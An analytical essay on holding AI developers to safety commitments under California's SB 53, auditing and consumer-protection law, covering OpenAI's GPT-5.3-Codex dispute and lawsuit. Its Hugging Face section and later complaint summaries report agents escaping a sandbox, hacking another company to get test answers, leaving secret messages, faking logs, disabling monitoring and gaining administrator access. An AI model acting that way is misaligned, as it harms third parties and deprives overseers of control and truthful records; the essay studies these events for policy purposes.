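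SB 53 also protects a smaller group, called covered employees, when they report dangers that break no law. It defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can take it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate.

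It isn't clear how many people this definition includes. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A broad reading could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. The courts may have to decide, and until they do, some employees may not know whether they are covered.

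Large developers must also set up an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly and its board quarterly. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law for this secure channel and for requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace. However, nothing explicitly prohibits a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously, and identifying them would be easier if only a small team could use the channel.

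The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Employees can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, which is probably a stronger deterrent. They have no explicit protection for going to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

### The late amendments and the sponsors' answer

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before Newsom signed the bill, narrowed who was protected. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the change excluded thousands of low- and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers and outside partners. The experts Newsom had asked for advice had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

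Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that whistleblowers would now need a crystal ball. They would have to show that a problem could reach the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer may well see that a safeguard is failing without being able to estimate the casualties.

SB 53 gives employees more protection than some of the criticism suggests. The law protects covered employees before harm occurs, because they can report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as foreseeable. The newspaper's comparison with other industries wrongly lists SB 53 as offering no such protection. Employees outside the covered group also have some protection, because they can report violations.

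Still, the gap is serious. SB 53 protects a junior engineer who reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires. If the same engineer complains that the framework requires too few tests, the law protects the complaint only if the engineer counts as a covered employee. It generally doesn't protect contractors in either case, although the Institute for Law & AI notes that frontier companies often use them for safety testing.

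The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored the bill. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told the San Francisco Public Press that extending protection to too many people would increase the number who might use it unfairly against companies. He said Encode had tried to balance protecting the public with the labs' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes.

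Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude most staff from SB 53's protections, though companies have a legitimate interest in doing so. The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to competitors or the press. A contractor protected for writing to the Attorney General would still have no right to publish the company's code. Gandhi's argument is stronger when applied to the number of complaints, since officials with little technical expertise might struggle to sort through hundreds.

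The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his spokesperson declined to say who had been involved. Wiener defended the law as a bold step because it protects people who report practices that are unsafe but may be legal. The newspaper replied that laws for aviation, cars and railways have done this for years and also cover contractors.

### One promise under three checks

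In 2028, the developer of Larch, the invented family of models, promises in its framework that "we test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before internal deployment." On 3 April, 40 engineers start using Larch 6 in what the company calls a pilot. The company finishes its tests on 10 April and opens the model to all staff on 12 April, which it records as the date of internal deployment. The tests used a version from March, and the company has since trained the model further on hacking tasks.

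| Who checks | Evidence they could obtain | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor, early in 2029 | Test reports, approval records, access logs and model version numbers | Spoken instructions, records the company withholds, and whether the tests were hard enough |
| Embedded evaluator, in April 2028 | The tests as they happen, and results from the evaluator's own tests of the newer version | Projects outside the agreed access, including the pilot if nobody mentions it |
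| Engineer in the pilot | The date work began, and messages explaining why managers called it a pilot | Tests by other teams, and records the engineer has no permission to open |

By its own records, the company kept its promise, because it tested Larch 6 two days before the date it recorded. An auditor who checked only the test report and the approval record would agree. An auditor who asked for access logs from before 12 April would find the pilot, but would have to decide whether a pilot counts as internal deployment. If the framework doesn't define the term, the company could reasonably dispute a finding against it.

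The embedded evaluator is best placed to notice that the tests used an old version, and is the only one of the three likely to measure whether the difference between versions matters. If the newer version were much better at hacking, the evaluator could warn the company in April, in time to restrict access. The auditor would see the same records about nine months later.

Because breaking the framework would violate SB 53, the engineer could report the pilot to the Attorney General and be protected from retaliation, even if they weren't a covered employee. If the promise had appeared only in a blog post, the engineer would have to argue that the promise was a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A contractor who ran the tests and noticed the wrong version number would not be protected on either ground.

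A company could reduce the disagreement by making the promise more precise, for example by promising to finish testing "before anyone outside the evaluation team uses the model" and to repeat the tests after further training. The pilot would then clearly breach the promise, and an auditor could prove it by comparing the date the pilot began with the date testing finished.

In a survey answer, OpenAI described outside testers finishing after broad internal use. This doesn't mean OpenAI broke a promise, but it shows why readers need to know which tests a company means and when it finished them.

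### Independence, capacity and cost

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors, though it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

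The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a company's compliance with a loosely worded framework. But the study is a reason to worry about the Illinois system, in which the developer hires its own auditor. California's ban on payments that depend on the result would not solve the problem alone, because an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the company.

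That pressure could be especially strong in AI, where auditors will have few possible clients. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only one company, OpenAI, publicly known to meet SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer. Even if ten companies qualify by 2028, an auditor that specialises in this work could lose a tenth of its market by offending one of them. A state could avoid this pressure by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee.

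The shortage of auditors is more manageable because there are few developers. A few competent teams could handle the first Illinois audits, but they would have to understand both auditing and how companies test frontier models. Former employees of developers have much of this experience, but independence rules rightly bar some of them from auditing their old employers. Illinois is also starting two years earlier than California's abandoned proposal would have. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

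Cost may be a bigger concern for small auditors than for the companies they audit. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold 0.4% of its annual revenue. AB 1405 lets the state recover its reasonable costs from auditors through annual registration fees. High fees could drive out small nonprofits and university groups, though auditors of many other kinds of AI system will also share the state's costs.

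Confidentiality is harder to resolve, because companies will show more to people who promise to publish less. An auditor may need to see security weaknesses or unreleased research that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to disclose. But the auditor could publish, without revealing much of that material, the audit's scope, the promises it checked, whether the company kept each one, and what it asked to see but didn't get. AB 1405 already requires most of this in the auditor's report to the company.

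## Enforcing a published commitment

After an auditor or employee has shown that a company broke a commitment, someone still has to impose consequences. Most of the commitments considered so far fail at this step. In 2026 OpenAI became the main test of whether the law can enforce such commitments. A watchdog accused it in February of ignoring its own safety framework, its agents broke into another company's systems in July, and California sued it in November.

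### Five routes to a consequence

| Route | Who can use it | What they have to prove | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency statute, such as SB 53 | The state Attorney General | The company departed from its framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk | A fine for each violation |
| Consumer-protection law | Attorneys general, some local prosecutors, the FTC, and customers who lost money or property | A business practice was unlawful or unfair, or a statement was likely to mislead people | Court orders, repayment and, in some cases, fines |
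| Contract | The other party to the contract | The promise was part of the contract and the company broke it, usually causing a loss | Damages, or whatever remedy the contract provides |
| Conditions agreed with a regulator | The regulator | The company departed from a condition | Depends on the agreement and the regulator's other powers |
| Reputation | Anyone | Nothing, though evidence helps | Lost customers, staff and goodwill |

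SB 53 is the most direct route because it turns a company's own framework into a legal duty, but it has only one enforcer and mostly concerns catastrophic risk. Consumer-protection law covers anything a company chooses to tell the public. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To show that a statement was fraudulent under the UCL, the state must prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property, so a ChatGPT user who merely felt misled about how OpenAI tests its models would struggle to sue.

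The "unlawful" part of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets the state base a claim on a breach of another law, even if that law has no penalty of its own. For example, the Institute for Law & AI expects California to enforce its training-data law, AB 2013, through the UCL.

Contracts work best for customers who negotiated the terms. If a hospital's agreement requires an AI company to delete prompts within 30 days and the company keeps them for a year, the hospital has a clear claim. But few contracts include promises about how a company tests unreleased models, and the people a failed test might harm may not be customers.

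Anyone suing over a broken promise must also file in time. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, claimed that the company had accepted his money and then abandoned its original nonprofit mission. According to ArcaMax, a jury rejected the suit because he had waited too long to file it. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

Reputational pressure is the quickest way to enforce a published commitment, since a critic can post an accusation on the day of a release, but it is also the least reliable. Four companies weakened their promises to pause and still got the four best grades for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index.

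The statutory route may not last. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts are worried about the challenge to AB 2013 by Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). If the appeals court decides that the law violates the First Amendment, its reasoning could undermine other AI disclosure laws. Consumer-protection law would then matter more, because it mainly punishes misleading statements rather than requiring disclosure.

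### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before releasing a model with that rating.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without some of the safeguards its framework required. If so, OpenAI also broke SB 53. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

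| Point in dispute | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities | Whenever a model is high-risk for cybersecurity | Only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy | OpenAI can't rule it out, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work | It showed none in indirect tests, and internal experts agreed |
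| Whether the wording is clear | If it wasn't, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release | It is ambiguous, and the model's system card explains what OpenAI meant |

In the system card, OpenAI describes treating the model as high-risk and "activating the associated safeguards". This doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about which safeguards are associated with the rating.

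OpenAI's reading is possible and has some logic, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long has less opportunity to go wrong unnoticed. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also published its explanation when it released the model, which is late for a rule about what must happen before a release.

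OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high threshold for hacking, but applied the rating anyway as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. In that case, it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment to conclude that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI could have been equally cautious in both cases, but its framework apparently didn't require that, and an enforcer can only hold a company to what its framework says.

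To win a case under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to either persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was correct or, under OpenAI's reading, prove that the model had long-range autonomy, using tests that OpenAI considers imperfect. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a strong reason to write them clearly, but SB 53 doesn't include one.

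The dispute also shows a gap in the law, which requires companies to publish and justify material changes. OpenAI presented its statement as a clarification. If a court accepted that, a company could narrow a promise without following that rule by calling the change a clarification.

The only official response that Nolan reported came from a representative of the Attorney General, who said the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The suit that California filed in November centres on a different event. The allegation therefore remains unproven, and companies still don't know how a court would read an ambiguous framework.

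Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The dispute shows that even such a modest requirement can be hard to enforce when the company chooses the wording.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Agents running on the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its testing.

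At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, compared the incident with the legal definition and reached a less certain answer.

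| Category of critical safety incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, without authorisation and causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt, even if OpenAI lost control |
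| Deception of the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

An incident must meet several conditions to fall into the last category. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, because the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have just used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

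In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported more evidence about the incident. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than breaking out of a sandbox. Snow testified 16 days before the report came out, so his assessment may not account for this evidence.

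Arnold and Llerena think the exception for tests arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking on a set task and apparently didn't plan for an attack on a real company.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking makes a disaster more likely in general, but so do most improvements in what models can do. Arnold and Llerena point out that this incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is far from an event that kills dozens of people. The state could reply that a model that escapes, coordinates with hundreds of copies and falsifies its records has shown several of the abilities such an event would require. Both positions are reasonable, and a developer's lawyers would choose the one that avoids a report.

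This points to a flaw in the law's design. To know whether to report an incident, a developer must first decide whether it involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe, but officials often need a report to find those things out. The law therefore works badly for new kinds of incidents, though it works well for those already understood.

The state might not have learned much even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. A report could leave out how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

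The public knows more than that because OpenAI chose to publish an account and let outsiders investigate under limits it set. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The report was therefore useful for understanding the agents, but not for judging whether OpenAI had kept its promises about controlling them.

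Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The law gives legislators few ways to find out.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

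The caption of California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and the state's law on public nuisance. It names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group. The opening paragraphs make three main accusations:

- OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, and these statements were misleading;
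- it missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems;
- it obstructed the state's investigation.

Neither the caption nor those paragraphs mention SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, which describes the complaint in some detail, lists two claims, one under each of the cited laws. Reuters' report, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) don't mention SB 53 either.

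SB 53 could still be part of the case. The state could allege a breach of SB 53 within its first claim, under the "unlawful" part of the UCL, without citing the law on the complaint's cover. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If any of those policies were in OpenAI's published framework, the same facts could support a case under SB 53.

The state has good reasons to rely on the older law, the UCL. Under SB 53, it would have to connect each false statement to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could defend any statement it made reasonably and in good faith. The UCL covers a misleading assurance about sandboxes even if no one can show a risk of 50 deaths. The UCL case also doesn't depend on whether Cal OES was right about the reporting threshold.

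#### What the state would have to prove

The claim about misleading statements will depend heavily on what OpenAI wrote. "Robust" monitoring is a matter of degree, and OpenAI could argue that good monitoring sometimes fails. According to the complaint, OpenAI also assured the public that it conducted tests under strict control and with constant oversight. A claim of constant oversight is easier to disprove, particularly since OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But that wording is the state's paraphrase, and the court will want to see OpenAI's own words in context.

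The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI could reply that its agents reached a limited number of organisations, and that testing a model's hacking ability before release protects the public by revealing what the model can do. The court would then have to decide how much weight to give harm that hasn't happened yet.

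In its complaint, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI admitted that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No scorecard or transparency report had revealed that number before the investigation did, which illustrates the value of an official who can demand answers.

But the state says OpenAI gave it far too little in response to its subpoenas. It alleges that the company provided public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents. When the state served its subpoena, a spokesperson said OpenAI would provide information about the incident and its response.

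#### What the state wants

The state wants a court order that makes OpenAI stop the alleged violations and test its models safely. It also seeks the return of money OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance, they would owe $5 billion. In an unrelated complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the California Department of Justice says these penalties are mandatory for each act of unfair competition, so a court that finds violations can't simply waive them.

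The court order is probably the more important remedy. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to have outsiders approve its sandboxes before it tests a model with the safeguards off. That would be stricter than anything in SB 53, which lets each company choose its own precautions. Some people will object that a judge shouldn't impose requirements that the Legislature chose not to pass. The state can answer that the general duty not to endanger the public is much older than AI, and that a newer law that requires less doesn't exempt OpenAI from it.

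#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to.

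Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent them. The disclosures are less helpful against the claim about misleading statements, because a company that can't reliably contain its models can still avoid telling the public that it does. The limits OpenAI placed on the investigators also make the independent reports weaker evidence.

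OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and better controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations, and OpenAI may have evidence that the complaint leaves out.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI had already made promises to California and Delaware when its agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2025 the company needed both states' attorneys general to accept its plan to make its business a more conventional for-profit company. They had this power because state officials supervise nonprofits, and OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit based in California and incorporated in Delaware.

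California attorney general Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that includes security commitments. One is to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, published similar conditions in October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' financial interests.

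These conditions cover who inside the company can overrule its managers, which SB 53 barely addresses. They are also harder to change than a voluntary policy. Anthropic could remove its pause commitment by publishing a new version of its policy, but OpenAI can't release itself from a binding agreement with a state.

Outsiders can do little to check these commitments, though. Suppose the committee approved a model after a ten-minute discussion. OpenAI would have complied on paper, and only someone with the minutes or a witness could show that the review was a formality. The rule on directors is even harder to check because it concerns what they consider when they make a decision. A director who wanted to release a model for commercial reasons could easily describe the decision in terms of the mission.

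Members of the public generally have to ask the regulator to act. ArcaMax reports that the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. He can decline such requests. A regulator who approved a deal may also be slow to admit that its conditions aren't working, although Bonta sued OpenAI about a year after accepting the restructuring.

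Neither of the two claims in his suit is for breach of the restructuring agreement. The state may have seen no breach, or it may have thought the other claims easier to prove. Either way, it is still unclear what would happen if OpenAI departed from the conditions.

### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

If companies can face consequences for what they say, they have reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them. The cases against OpenAI show both pressures but are too recent to show which is stronger.

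Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman shows how wording affects whether a commitment can be enforced. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes both a statement on OpenAI's website that safety is core to its mission and advertisements telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT. A court would struggle to decide when a mission statement becomes false, but the "always-on" claim is false if the protections fail in a single conversation with a teenager. A lawyer reviewing both statements before publication would therefore ask for changes to the advertisement.

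In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's best defence was that its framework was ambiguous. A company with a clearer rule would have had more trouble explaining its conduct, so other developers may conclude that precise language is a liability.

Disclosing problems can also hurt a company. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that some agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Though using a company's admissions against it is normal in a lawsuit, and the public would hardly want the state to ignore them, a rival that never looked for such problems would have nothing to admit. Arnold and Llerena similarly note that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones.

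State laws and business customers require companies to disclose some things, but the nuisance claim against OpenAI may do the most to weaken the incentive to say little. The claim concerns how the company tested its models, not what it promised, so a developer with no published policy would be just as exposed. If the claim succeeds, publishing nothing will protect a company less, and a company that has published precise safeguards and followed them will have better evidence that it behaved responsibly. If the state wins only on the misleading statements, company lawyers will have a stronger reason to recommend vague statements.

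On 16 September, while Bonta was investigating it, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. The company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. This is better than deciding case by case, but "err on the side of" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. A promise to publish every escape from a sandbox within 30 days would be easier to enforce, but riskier for the company to make.

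Legislators could reduce the problem by treating prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment. A company that reported an incident within a week might face a lower penalty than one that concealed it until the victim found out. The incident would still have consequences, so companies couldn't use disclosure to excuse careless testing.

### Proposals to repair SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes it as the first major developer to request changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

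OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The table tests this definition on several events from the past year and on one hypothetical theft.

| Event | Would OpenAI's definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Yes |
| Access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, as alleged in California's complaint | Yes, if the data was confidential and the agents bypassed a control |
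| The hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents | Perhaps not, if the agents took no confidential information |
| Agents gaining administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, as alleged in the complaint | No, because no other organisation was involved |
| Thieves copying a model's weights without hurting anyone | No, because the model did nothing |

The word "could" broadens the definition to include failed attempts. But the definition leaves out an agent that takes over its developer's own systems, which may be the clearest sign that the developer has lost control. The proposal would have covered the July incident that embarrassed OpenAI, but would do little about disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Still, a company makes a real concession when it asks for a duty that its own recent conduct would have triggered.

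Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is harmed. Developers would also report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced hacking or biological abilities, or expose a failure of safety practices. Because legislators can't predict every such event, Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the list by regulation. They would also give officials investigative powers, since a short report is unlikely to cover questions that nobody thought of in advance.

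Companies would object to the cost, and officials might receive more reports than they could read. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a brief notice while still dealing with an incident and a full report afterwards. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which companies could submit in anonymous, combined form. These would help officials spot patterns across the industry, but officials couldn't use them to hold a particular company to its promise, so a state would need named reports at least for serious incidents.

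They also warn against tying a reporting duty to a risk assessment that has no minimum standards. A company could then avoid reporting a problem by not looking hard for it. California's quarterly summaries on internal use have this weakness, because SB 53 requires a summary of any assessment the company makes but lets the company decide how thorough the assessment is.

In November, the experts whom Governor Newsom convened recommended making independent testing mandatory, which addresses a different weakness. An outside laboratory could have measured GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, so the state wouldn't have had to rely on OpenAI's own experts, but testing would not have settled what the framework meant.

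Mandatory testing might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, depending on what the testers examined. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability, and an outsider running the same test in the same sandbox might have had the same result. A requirement to also test the sandbox, before a developer puts a model with its safeguards off inside it, would address what failed in July.
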